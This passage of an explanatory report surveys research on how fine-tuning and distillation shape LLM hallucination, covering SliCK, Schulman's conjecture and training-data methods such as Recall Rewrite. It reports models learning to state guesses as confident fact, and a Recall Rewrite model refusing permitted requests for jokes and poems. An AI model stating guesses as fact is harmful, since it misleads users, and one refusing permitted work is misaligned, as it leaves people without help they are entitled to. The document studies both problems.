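A developer cannot tell from these averages whether a particular model knows a particular date. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) introduces a procedure for finding out, called SliCK (Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge).

A base model may not treat a bare question as something to answer, so each prompt begins with four worked examples of the same type. A prompt asking for a capital, for example, first lists four other places with their capitals. SliCK uses ten such prompts for each question, with different randomly chosen examples. For each prompt, it records one answer made by always taking the most likely next token and 16 made by sampling, which sometimes picks less likely tokens. A program compares all 170 answers with the correct one and puts the question in one of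 four categories.

| Category | 10 most-likely answers | 160 sampled answers | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All correct | Not used | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Not used | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | At least one correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

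The shares are for Google's PaLM 2-S base model on a large set of questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

The capital of Toledo District in Belize is Punta Gorda. PaLM 2-S gave that answer under some prompts and Belmopan, the national capital, under others. If Punta Gorda was the most likely answer under six of the ten prompts, the score is 0.6 and the question is MaybeKnown. If all ten of those answers were wrong but five of the 160 sampled answers were right, the question would be WeaklyKnown. It would be Unknown only if all 170 answers were wrong.

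The results vary a lot by type of question. For capitals, including those of districts and provinces, 61% of the questions were HighlyKnown and 8% Unknown. For people's birthplaces, 5% were HighlyKnown and 53% Unknown.

The categories also predicted the model's accuracy after fine-tuning. After a short run on a natural mix of questions, it answered 98% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly, 68% of the MaybeKnown, 14% of the WeaklyKnown and 2% of the Unknown. None of the test questions had been in the fine-tuning data, so the model had to rely on what it had learned before fine-tuning.

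SliCK still makes mistakes in both directions. It counts an answer as correct only if the wording matches exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers marked wrong, 10 were paraphrases of the expected answer or were more or less specific than it. The choice of worked examples also changes the model's answers, and SliCK mislabelled more answerable questions as Unknown when it used fewer than ten prompts.

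Lucky guesses can make a model seem to know an answer it doesn't. If a model guessed evenly among 365 days, it would have about a 35% chance of naming the right one at least once in 160 tries, and the question would then count as WeaklyKnown. Sampled answers are rarely spread so evenly, but a single correct sample on a question with few possible answers is not proof of knowledge.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. At 170 answers per question, running it on all 52,002 of Alpaca's examples would mean generating about 8.8 million answers. Many of those examples ask for an email or an essay, so there is no single correct answer to match, and Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that SliCK would need adapting for long answers.

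### Facts a model holds but fails to recall

A label of Unknown means the model did not produce the fact when asked in this way, but the fact may still be stored in its parameters. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts at either task.

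They then asked about the fact without the article, using two direct questions and two reversed ones. For example, a model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To count as knowing a fact, a model had to answer all four questions correctly more often than not.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. Rare facts were only slightly less likely to be stored than popular ones, but their recall rate was often more than 25 percentage points lower. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models stored but could not recall directly.

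Those figures are for very large models and shouldn't be applied to a 4-billion-parameter model. Calderon and colleagues found that larger models mainly store more facts, which suggests that more of a small model's failures involve facts it never stored. The test for knowledge is also strict, since a model that fails one reversed question does not count as knowing the fact.

A chatbot may give a visitor the wrong date for the lighthouse because the model never stored the right one, or because it stored the date but failed to recall it. The remedy depends on which happened. Better prompts or intermediate reasoning may bring out a stored fact, but a missing one has to come from further training or from a document. SliCK cannot distinguish the two cases, so in the rest of this report "unknown" means only that the base model did not produce the fact under repeated questioning.

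### What this implies about the Tanzania error

Alpaca's claim that Dar es Salaam is the capital of Tanzania does not look like a typical case of a missing fact. Kalai and colleagues observe that most national capitals appear many times in training text, so the share seen only once is close to zero. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an error here, though it does not rule one out. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that one pass through Wikipedia might present the capital of the United States 1,000 times. Tanzania's surely appears less often, but still far more than the opening date of a small lighthouse. A lack of storage is also an unlikely explanation, since one capital takes up almost none of the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters.

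Any other explanation of the mistake is an inference. If outdated text taught LLaMA the wrong capital, the theorem would not cover it, because the theorem assumes error-free text. The Toledo District example shows that a base model can make a similar mistake before any fine-tuning, naming a better-known capital instead of the right one.

Running SliCK on LLaMA 7B would help test this. If the model answered "Dodoma" to some of the ten prompts and "Dar es Salaam" to others, its answer was already unstable before Stanford fine-tuned the model.

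## Training on a stronger model's answers

Stanford made Alpaca by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B on answers generated by text-davinci-003, which must have learned many facts that LLaMA 7B had not. This training could have taught LLaMA those facts, the manner of answering, or both. In a 2023 talk, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman predicted that a small model trained this way would learn to hallucinate more often.

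### Schulman's conjecture

According to The Decoder, a news site that reported on the talk, Schulman described a base model as holding a kind of graph of the facts in its training text. Fine-tuning on example answers, also called behaviour cloning, teaches the model a procedure for turning that graph into replies. One example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "Sci-Fi". If the base model has already learned this fact, the example teaches it to state facts it has learned. Another example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". If the film was not in the base model's training text, the example teaches it to give a name it has not learned.

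The lighthouse example shows how this could happen. Suppose a stronger model correctly answers that keepers first lit the lamp in 1858, and a developer trains a small model on that reply. Before training, the small model would state a year without hedging only 10% of the time, and would then spread its probability evenly over 100 possible years. Ignoring the other words, the penalty is −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, for not hedging, plus −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, for the year.

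Training can reduce this total of 6.9 in two ways. If the model learns to state a year flatly, the 2.3 falls almost to zero, and the same habit lowers the penalty on every other training question about a date. If the model learns that this lighthouse dates from 1858, the 4.6 falls, but that helps with only one question. Schulman's conjecture is, in effect, that the model mostly learns the habit. A model that has learned it will name a year almost every time when asked about another lighthouse whose date it never learned, and will be right about 1% of the time.

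If the small model had already given 1858 a probability of 0.9, the same example would have done no harm, since an unhedged answer suits a fact the model knows. The developer can't tell the two cases apart by reading the example, because the answer is correct in both.

Leo Gao had made a similar argument in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021), using the identity

P(x) = Σ_h P(x|h)·P(h)

Here x is the reply and h is information that the demonstrator, a person or model, had and the imitator lacks, such as the opening year. An imitator that matches P(x) behaves as if it first drew a year at random from its own probability distribution over years, P(h), and then wrote what someone who knew that year would write, P(x|h). The reply does not show that the year was a guess. Gao also described the opposite mismatch, in which the imitator has more information than the demonstrator and learns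 to act as if it had less.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, applied Schulman's argument to the popular practice of training open models on GPT outputs. The argument covers only questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, so training on a stronger model's emails or summaries of supplied texts should be safe. An imitation model may also copy the stronger model's abstentions and decline questions that it could have answered. Goldberg argued that memorising a training answer without generalising from it is harmless but not very useful.

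Readers raised two objections under Goldberg's post. One was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, reported less hallucination after supervised fine-tuning than before it. But that paper counted details that models made up in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, whereas Schulman's conjecture is about answers from memory. The other objection, which is harder to dismiss, was that if fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, training on "Solo" may also teach it the name of the film, just as more pre-training would. Experiments would be needed to tell whether a model learns the fact or the habit faster.

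### Broad and narrow imitation

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested how much of a stronger model's ability an imitation model gains. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers, using between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. The main dataset combined about 50,000 conversations shared on the website ShareGPT, a public collection of ChatGPT answers, and exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

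About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. Alpaca's near-tie with text-davinci-003 came from the same kind of comparison.

Results were much worse on tests with fixed answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions about subjects covered in Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31%.

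| Base model | No imitation data | Broad ChatGPT data | Short factual answers from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| LLaMA 13B | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Training on the broad data made both models less accurate. Adding more of it didn't improve scores on this test, a coding test or a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, but using a larger base model improved scores on all three.

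Meanwhile, the answers looked more and more like ChatGPT's. GPT-4, as judge, found an authoritative tone in 57% of the untuned LLaMA's answers and in 99% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training and 81% after 150 million tokens. A second ChatGPT answer to the same question was also a list 83% of the time.

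The crowd workers could see an answer's tone and layout but often could not check its content. Gudibande and colleagues give the example of a question about how actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning improve on the REINFORCE method. Like ChatGPT, their best imitation model gave an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, but its answer was completely wrong. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so using a strong model as the judge did not solve the problem.

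The last column of the table looks like an exception. To build this narrow dataset, the researchers took ten question-and-answer pairs from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style, with answers a few words long. Training on these pairs closed 5 points of the 14-point gap to ChatGPT for the 7B model and 7 points of the 11-point gap for the 13B model.

Some of the gain probably comes from format. The test accepts an answer only if it matches the expected wording, so "1858" passes while a friendly sentence about keepers and lamps may fail. LLaMA learned a conversational style from the broad data, which may account for part of the drop to 10% and 15%; Gudibande and colleagues suspected such a mismatch. From the narrow data it learned the short style that the test rewards. The 6,000 generated pairs are also unlikely to have contained the answers to many of the test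 questions, so the narrow training probably helped LLaMA mainly to state facts it had already learned, which fits Schulman's picture of fine-tuning.

The experiment doesn't show whether imitation teaches a model to guess, because accuracy doesn't distinguish wrong answers from missing ones. Suppose an untuned model gets 17 of 100 questions right, gets 43 wrong and gives off-topic replies to the other 40. If training makes it answer everything, with 22 right and 78 wrong, its accuracy rises but it hallucinates far more. Gudibande and colleagues repeated Schulman's warning against training on facts that the base model lacks, but did not test it.

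### The blind guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the part about guessing. They call a training example unfamiliar if the base model does badly on its question before fine-tuning. Their hypothesis is that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question, so it learns the one response that works best across all of them. They call this response an intelligent "blind guess":

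P_unf(y) = argmin over P(y) of Σ L(P(y), s_i), summed over all (x_i, s_i) in D_unf

- D_unf is the set of unfamiliar training examples.
- x_i is the question in an example, and s_i is the answer that the model should give.
- P(y) is a single set of probabilities for the possible answers, used for every question.
- L is the training penalty.

The guess is blind because x_i does not appear inside L, so the model gives the same probabilities whatever the question. In supervised fine-tuning, the penalty is −ln P(s_i), and the total is lowest when P(y) matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. If half of those answers are B and half are C, the best blind guess gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each, for an average penalty of 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D would raise the average penalty to 1.39.

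Kang and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right letter a probability below about 0.7, and made half of the training examples unfamiliar. In one version of the data, the answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the answers to familiar questions were still spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C.

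On familiar test questions, both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model trained on evenly distributed letters moved towards 25% for each letter, and those of the model trained on skewed letters moved towards 50% B and 50% C. The second result links the fallback to the unfamiliar training examples specifically, because falling back on the average of all the training answers would have moved the predictions towards 37.5% each for B and C and 12.5% each for A and D. But choosing a letter is not much like inventing a date, and the test had no option for admitting ignorance.

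The second experiment used TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. The team asked the base model each question 12 times and counted the question as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. A question the model got right five times was therefore unfamiliar, although SliCK, the sorting procedure of Gekhman and colleagues, would probably not label it Unknown. The team then trained the model on three versions of the data.

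| Training answers | Replies as test questions become less familiar |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, placed at random | A mixture that doesn't depend on familiarity |

Every answer in the top row's training data was correct, yet the model still learned to give wrong answers to questions whose answers it didn't know. The random placement is the most useful part of the design because it rules out the possibility that a model abstains more simply because it has seen more abstentions. The number of abstentions was the same, so the difference came from placing them on questions the model could not answer. A developer who adds a few thousand "I don't know" replies at random to the training data should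 therefore expect a chatbot that abstains at random.

The correct answers in this experiment came from the dataset, not a stronger model, so the effect is not limited to imitation. A human expert's answers could cause it too. Kang and colleagues found a similar fallback with reinforcement learning.

Kang and colleagues used LoRA in all their experiments. LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones, so the experiments don't answer the objection about full fine-tuning. None of the three TriviaQA versions left out the unfamiliar questions, so the comparison doesn't show whether leaving them out would by itself make a model guess less. They acknowledge that their account describes completely unfamiliar questions, whereas many real questions are partly familiar, and that they trained models for single tasks, not as general chatbots.

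In 2026, Becker and colleagues used data closer to a real chatbot's training data. They started from conversations written by volunteers, split the answers into individual claims and checked which claims Qwen3 4B could recall before fine-tuning. They then made three versions of the data with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, but varied the share of known claims in the other 1,777 answers. The table shows how the resulting models did on the biographies of 500 people.

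| Known share of factual claims in training | Biographies declined | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 52% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 40% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39% | 3,680 |

Replacing half of the known claims with unknown ones did almost as much damage as replacing all of them. The jump in declined biographies occurred even though all three versions contained the same number of refusals. The likely reason, as Kang and colleagues' random control suggests, is that when the answers contain only known claims, the refusals mark the line between what the model knows and what it doesn't. Unknown claims in the answers would make that line less clear.

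But the model trained only on known claims also made the fewest true statements. Becker and colleagues ran this test on one base model and one dataset, and they could not keep the answers equal in length. Answers with only known claims averaged 16.5 claims, compared with 12.6 for those with only unknown claims. Even so, the test is the most direct evidence for Schulman's conjecture in ordinary instruction data.

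### What small models copy now

Newer studies show that small models can learn skills from stronger ones, contrary to the earlier claim that imitation copies only style. There is much less evidence that they learn facts this way. Researchers now usually call the process distillation, and call the stronger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. In some forms of distillation, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next token, which carry more information than the finished text.

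*Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on how a stronger teacher affects a student's skills. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 939,000 instruction examples. Distillation from a larger teacher trained on the same examples gave no improvement over ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with average scores of 51.5 and 51.6. With a stronger teacher, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the student's average rose by about 4%. The five tests covered reasoning, science and following instructions, but none measured how well the student recalled obscure facts in its own words.

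Training a model on a stronger model's answers often makes it less accurate on closed-book questions. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared five models before and after supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's written reasoning, using TriviaQA and SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions. Average scores across the two tests fell for all five models, by between 0.4 and 9.6 points. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, lost the most. After training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 47.2% on TriviaQA and from 7.2% to 3.9% on SimpleQA. Two of the larger models improved slightly on TriviaQA.

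Yao and colleagues also found that the probabilities these models gave their answers had become less reliable for predicting whether the answers were right. This matters for developers who want to use confidence to decide when the chatbot should abstain. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports higher hallucination rates on three other benchmarks for models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

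These losses don't prove Schulman's conjecture. The training data was long reasoning, not chat answers, and a fall in accuracy could mean that the student forgot facts, failed to recall them or went wrong in its reasoning. Yao and colleagues saw many cases of models repeating the same flawed reasoning. Kaplan and colleagues attribute much of the damage from fine-tuning to interference between new facts and similar ones the model had already learned. Models trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning did improve in Yao and colleagues' tests, but they were different models trained on different data, so reinforcement learning may not be the reason.

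*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) is a more controlled study. It used artificial tasks in which the researchers could give the teacher extra facts and extra skills separately. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and the teacher gives guidance on each token. The students learned the skills but not the facts. The paper also cites an earlier study in which a model did learn facts from a version of itself that had extra information, so the limit may depend on the set-up.

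*Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why facts transfer poorly. The researchers trained students with 1 billion parameters to match a teacher's probabilities. When the students started from scratch, moderate distillation improved both reasoning and factual recall. When the students had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens, distillation still improved reasoning, but the students recalled fewer facts than those trained on the same text without a teacher.

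The teacher's confidence seems to account for the difference. By the end of pre-training, the student had learned 67% of the facts in the fifth of the test where the teacher was most confident, but only 5% in the fifth where it was least confident. The facts the student had not learned were therefore mostly ones where the teacher was less confident. On the least certain of these, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer only about half as strongly as ordinary training did. A recipe like Alpaca's trains the student on the teacher's finished text, so where the teacher is not confident, the student may be trained on a wrong guess. He and colleagues found that with a larger teacher, the gap in recall narrowed or reversed after fine-tuning, partly because students trained without a teacher lost more of what they had learned during that stage.

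The split between style and accuracy also appears in very small models that work from a supplied text. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compared students with 0.6 billion parameters that learned from different teachers. The student of a reasoning model wrote better than the student of a non-reasoning model, but fewer of its outputs passed a check for faithfulness to the source (73.1% against 77.8%). The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that better writing brought better accuracy.

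The 2023 finding therefore still holds for facts. A developer can expect a good teacher model to improve how a small chatbot reasons and follows instructions, but should not rely on the teacher's answers to fill gaps in the base model's factual knowledge. It is less certain how much those answers would harm a present-day equivalent of Alpaca, because none of these newer studies trains a current base model on a stronger model's chat answers and counts its wrong answers separately from its abstentions.

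## Fitting the training answers to the model's knowledge

Suppose a training answer says that the lighthouse stands on the harbour wall and that keepers first lit it in 1858. Both statements are true, but the base model produces only the first when questioned repeatedly. Training on the whole answer may teach the chatbot to state dates it doesn't know, so the developer may want to change the answer before training. Becker and colleagues compared five ways of preparing the same set of answers.

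| Method | Starting text | What stays in | Lighthouse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | Original answer | Everything | On the harbour wall, lit in 1858 |
| FLAME | Base model's own answer | Everything | On the harbour wall, lit in 1871 |
| UNITcut | Original answer | Claims the base model finds likely enough | On the harbour wall |
| Evidence Rewrite | Base model's own answer, lengthened | Claims that Wikipedia supports | On the harbour wall |
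| Recall Rewrite | Original answer | Claims the base model can recall | On the harbour wall |

FLAME and Evidence Rewrite keep the original answer when a prompt, such as a request to shorten a supplied text, needs no facts from memory.

### Replacing, trimming or dropping answers

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) grew out of an experiment with Llama 2 7B. When the base model could consult documents while writing biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 39.1% to 55.4%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the document-based biographies and tested it without documents. It got 35.7% of its facts right, slightly less than the 37.9% it got after fine-tuning on biographies it had written from memory. The share fell to 23.5% after preference training that favoured the document-based biographies over those written from memory.

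To train a general chatbot, Lin and colleagues used answers written by a larger base model, Llama 2 70B. For each factual prompt, they showed the model similar prompts with human answers, then had it write ten answers. The chatbot trained on the model's answers made an average of 19.5 errors per biography, compared with 26.8 for one trained on the human answers. It also stated slightly fewer correct facts, 19.9 compared with 21.1.

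Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*. Their method, UNITcut, starts from the original answer and removes the claims that the base model finds least certain. For each token x in a claim, it looks at the tokens the base model considers most likely at that point. A second model picks out those that would preserve the meaning and those that would contradict it. The calculation is:

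c(x) = P(same meaning) / [P(same meaning) + P(contradiction)]

uncertainty of the claim = 1 − Π c(x), multiplying over all its tokens

Suppose that after "keepers first lit it in" the base model gives 1858 a probability of 0.2, other years 0.6 in total, and words such as "the" the remaining 0.2. If a year is one token, c is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If the claim's other tokens each have a probability of 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.75. UNITcut removes the quarter of claims in the dataset with the highest uncertainty, and a language model joins the rest into a fluent answer. Wu and colleagues chose a quarter for simplicity. A developer who keeps that setting will remove a quarter of the claims whether the base model's knowledge covers nearly all of them or hardly any.

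UNITcut raised the share of true claims in all 16 combinations of model and training data that Wu and colleagues tested. After training on one dataset of long answers, the share of true claims in biographies rose from 50% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 50% to 54% for Qwen2.5 14B. Wu and colleagues suggest that weaker models find more of the training data unfamiliar, though a comparison of two models from different families can't establish that. GPT-4o rated the Llama model's answers less informative after UNITcut, while its ratings for Qwen were mixed.

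A developer can also drop whole examples instead of rewriting them. Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried this on Alpaca's 52,002 examples in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*. In their method, NOVA, the base model answers each prompt several times, and examples rank higher when those answers agree with each other and with the training answer. Selecting on this agreement alone made the model worse at following instructions, so they added a quality score.

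Training on the 5% of examples most familiar to the model raised the factual score on biographies from 42.4% to 50.3%. Most of that gain probably doesn't depend on familiarity, because three methods that select examples for quality reached about 48% with the same amount of data.

Other methods keep the answers unchanged and change the training objective. *PRISM* (2026) describes two such methods. One lets the model reject training targets that don't match its knowledge, and the other replaces the single correct next token with probabilities spread over several tokens.

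### Recall Rewrite step by step

SliCK questions a base model about facts with short answers. Recall Rewrite similarly questions the model about each claim in a long answer. Becker and colleagues applied it to their 3,468 training pairs from the OASST1 dataset. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, carried out every step except answering the questions.

1. GPT-5 mini splits the answer into claims. It includes knowledge that the answer relies on without stating, such as the three-line form of a haiku. The dataset yielded 64,301 claims, about 18.5 per answer. Some 38% need no stored knowledge, for instance because they are opinions or follow from the prompt, and these always stay in.
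2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that should make sense on their own and not give away the answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
4. GPT-5 mini labels each of the ten answers as stating the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. A fixed rule then classifies the claim as known or unknown.
5. GPT-5 mini removes the unknown claims with the smallest edits it can. If too little is left, it replaces the answer with "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

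Let e_j be the number of answers to question j that state the claim, and d_j the number that contradict it. By default, a claim is known if both of these conditions hold:

- at least two questions have e_j ≥ 1;
- at most two questions have d_j ≥ 1.

The first condition guards against a single question that gives the answer away. The second allows for vague questions, which can have several correct answers.

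One training answer in OASST1 says that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. When asked five questions about this, Qwen3 4B's base model answered 27% all ten times, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy, not of matter alone. None of the five questions produced an answer that stated the claim, and all of them produced answers that contradicted it, so the claim failed both conditions. GPT-5 mini deleted the sentence, even though it was true, and left the rest of the answer unchanged.

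The rule can also remove a fact that the base model does recall. Another answer says that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven of the ten replies stated this in full, but the other three, each to a different question, named the wrong city. The claim easily met the first condition because all five questions had at least one correct reply, but it failed the second because three questions had a contradiction. A separate claim in the same answer already said that Warsaw was the capital, so the only new information in this one was the year, which nine of the ten replies got right.

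Such cases are fairly rare. Of the 8,199 claims that Recall Rewrite removed, 392 had appeared in at least six of the ten replies. Another 1,575 had no contradicting replies and failed only because too few replies stated them. The method removed about a fifth of the claims that needed stored knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. The other answers kept a median of 97% of their original length.

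Recall Rewrite tests whether the base model can recall a claim, not whether the claim is true. If LLaMA had consistently named Dar es Salaam as Tanzania's capital, and a training answer had made the same mistake, the method would have kept the mistake. A developer who uses a stronger model's answers therefore still needs to check them for errors.

### Results on a 4-billion-parameter model

Becker and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on each version of the data with the same settings. They tested the models on the 500 biographies and on WildHalu, a set of questions about 500 people, places, products and other subjects, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page. The table gives the number of supported claims and the approximate number of unsupported ones, calculated from the published percentages.

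| Training answers | WildHalu: share supported | WildHalu: supported / unsupported | Biographies declined | Biographies: share supported | Biographies: supported / unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 76.6% | 8,059 / 2,500 | 4 | 36.0% | 5,061 / 9,000 |
| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 / 2,900 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 / 9,800 |
| UNITcut | 81.2% | 8,111 / 1,900 | 3 | 45.1% | 5,043 / 6,100 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 / 1,900 | 6 | 42.3% | 3,663 / 5,000 |
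| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 / 1,200 | 252 | 56.2% | 2,561 / 2,000 |

Recall Rewrite has the highest share of supported claims on both tests. On biographies, it removed about 7,000 unsupported claims and lost 2,500 supported ones. UNITcut removed only about 2,900 unsupported claims but lost almost no supported ones. The shares in the table exclude declined prompts. Becker and colleagues also report FActScore, which counts a refusal as fully correct and so favours Recall Rewrite.

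Most of Recall Rewrite's gain on biographies comes from declining to write about people the ordinary model tends to get wrong. On the 248 biographies that both models wrote, the ordinary model averaged 14.7 supported and 15.6 unsupported claims, so about 49% of its claims were supported. Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 supported and 8.0 unsupported claims, or 56%. The overall supported share rose 20 points, from 36% to 56%. About 12 of those points come from leaving out the people Recall Rewrite declined to write about, and about 8 come from making fewer errors about the rest.

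The refusals were mostly for people the ordinary model got wrong. For 224 of the 252 people it declined to write about, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. One was Maja Jager, a Danish archer, whom the ordinary model described as a Swedish singer who had competed in Eurovision. The ordinary model wrote a mostly correct biography for only one of the 252, the Brazilian politician Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva.

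Recall Rewrite made more mistakes of this kind on WildHalu, where the ordinary model had been mostly right about 8 of the 55 subjects that Recall Rewrite declined. One was the blood thinner Lovenox, about which all 21 of the ordinary model's claims were correct. Recall Rewrite also still fabricates details, such as wings and a triangular tail when asked about the Pokémon Glaceon.

### Why FLAME did not help

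FLAME treats everything the base model writes as something it knows. But a base model that has not learned when the lighthouse opened will still write a year, perhaps 1871, and fine-tuning on that answer trains the chatbot to state a guess as fact. The developer has then replaced a true date the model didn't know with a false one. FLAME also discards the original answer, along with any facts in it that the base model knew but didn't mention.

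Evidence Rewrite tests the first explanation, because it also starts from the base model's own answers but removes claims that Wikipedia doesn't support. On biographies, 42.3% of its claims were supported, against 34.0% for FLAME. Part of this gain came from having the base model write a longer answer before the check. Without that step, the share was 37.8% and the trained model made only 2,453 supported claims, probably because the check had shortened the training answers.

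FLAME may have worked for Lin and colleagues because their base model was large. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 70B got 53.1% of its biographical facts right when given examples to imitate, so its own answers were a better source of training data than a small model's would be. Llama 2 7B got 39.1% right, and fine-tuning it on its own biographies did not raise that figure. This explanation is an inference, because nobody has run FLAME on small and large models under otherwise equal conditions.

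### Known claims and refusals

The methods in the table differ in several ways at once, so Becker and colleagues also ran an experiment that varied only the share of known claims. From each answer, they kept all the claims that needed no stored knowledge and the largest random selection of the other claims that gave the required share. On WildHalu, as on biographies, the share of supported claims was almost the same whether half of the training claims were known or none were.

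| Known share of factual claims in training | Claims per training answer | WildHalu subjects declined | Share supported | Number of supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 97 | 84.7% | 5,418 |
| 50% | 13.8 | 45 | 78.7% | 5,806 |
| 0% | 12.6 | 22 | 79.0% | 4,458 |

Even the model trained only on unknown claims did slightly better than ordinary SFT, which scored 76.6% on WildHalu. Its training data also contained 302 refusals and shorter answers, so some of Recall Rewrite's gain may come from those changes rather than from fitting the answers to the model's knowledge.

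In another experiment, Becker and colleagues kept the default rule but cut the refusals in the training data from 302 to 100. The model then declined 66 biographies instead of 252, and its share of supported claims fell from 56.2% to 43.9%. That is slightly below UNITcut's 45.1%, and the model also made far fewer supported claims than UNITcut (2,989 against 5,043). Refusals did little when the other answers contained only unknown claims, so Recall Rewrite seems to need both known claims and enough refusals.

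A stricter rule helped on biographies. With 100 refusals, the share rose from 43.9% to 49.8% when three questions had to have two correct replies each, and the number of supported claims rose slightly, to 3,198. On WildHalu, the stricter rule lowered the number of supported claims from 6,006 to 5,206 without improving the share.

The refusals also had side effects. In a test that mixed real concepts with invented ones, the Recall Rewrite model declined 66% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 44% for ordinary SFT, but only 71% of its refusals were correct, compared with 79% for ordinary SFT. On a test of following instructions, it refused 30 of 541 prompts, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. Those refusals account for its whole loss on that test. Its average over four general tests, including coding and maths, was 68.9, compared with 69.8 for ordinary SFT.

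The refusals of creative prompts probably come from faulty training examples. GPT-5 mini replaced seven answers with refusals even though it had removed no claims from them, including the answer to a simple logic puzzle about pizza. In another 107 cases, it substituted a refusal after removing at most a quarter of the claims that needed stored knowledge. Becker and colleagues suggest a rule against refusals when no claims have been removed, which would be easy to add.

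### A second model and the cost

The gains were smaller with OLMo 3 7B, a base model from Ai2. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 77.9% to 82.7% on WildHalu and from 37.3% to 47.3% on biographies. The model declined to write 120 biographies, up from 3, and the number of supported claims in the biographies it did write fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

Ai2 has published its own chatbot at each stage of training, which allows a rough comparison between the Recall Rewrite model and models that went through preference and reward training. On WildHalu, the Recall Rewrite model beat all of Ai2's versions, the best of which scored 78.5%. On biographies, Ai2's final version did better, with 4,860 supported claims (51.8% of its total), although it declined to write about 229 people. Ai2 used different data, and nobody has tested whether Recall Rewrite would still help a model that goes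 through those later stages.

Preparing the OASST1 data for Qwen3 4B cost $43.98 in GPT-5 mini fees, including $27.64 for writing the questions. That excludes the computing for the base model's roughly 400,000 replies. At the same rate per example, processing Alpaca's 52,002 examples would cost about $660, more than Stanford paid to generate them. Alpaca's shorter answers would probably lower that figure. The developer would also have to repeat the questioning for each new base model, since each model's knowledge differs.

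### When the loss of detail is worth it

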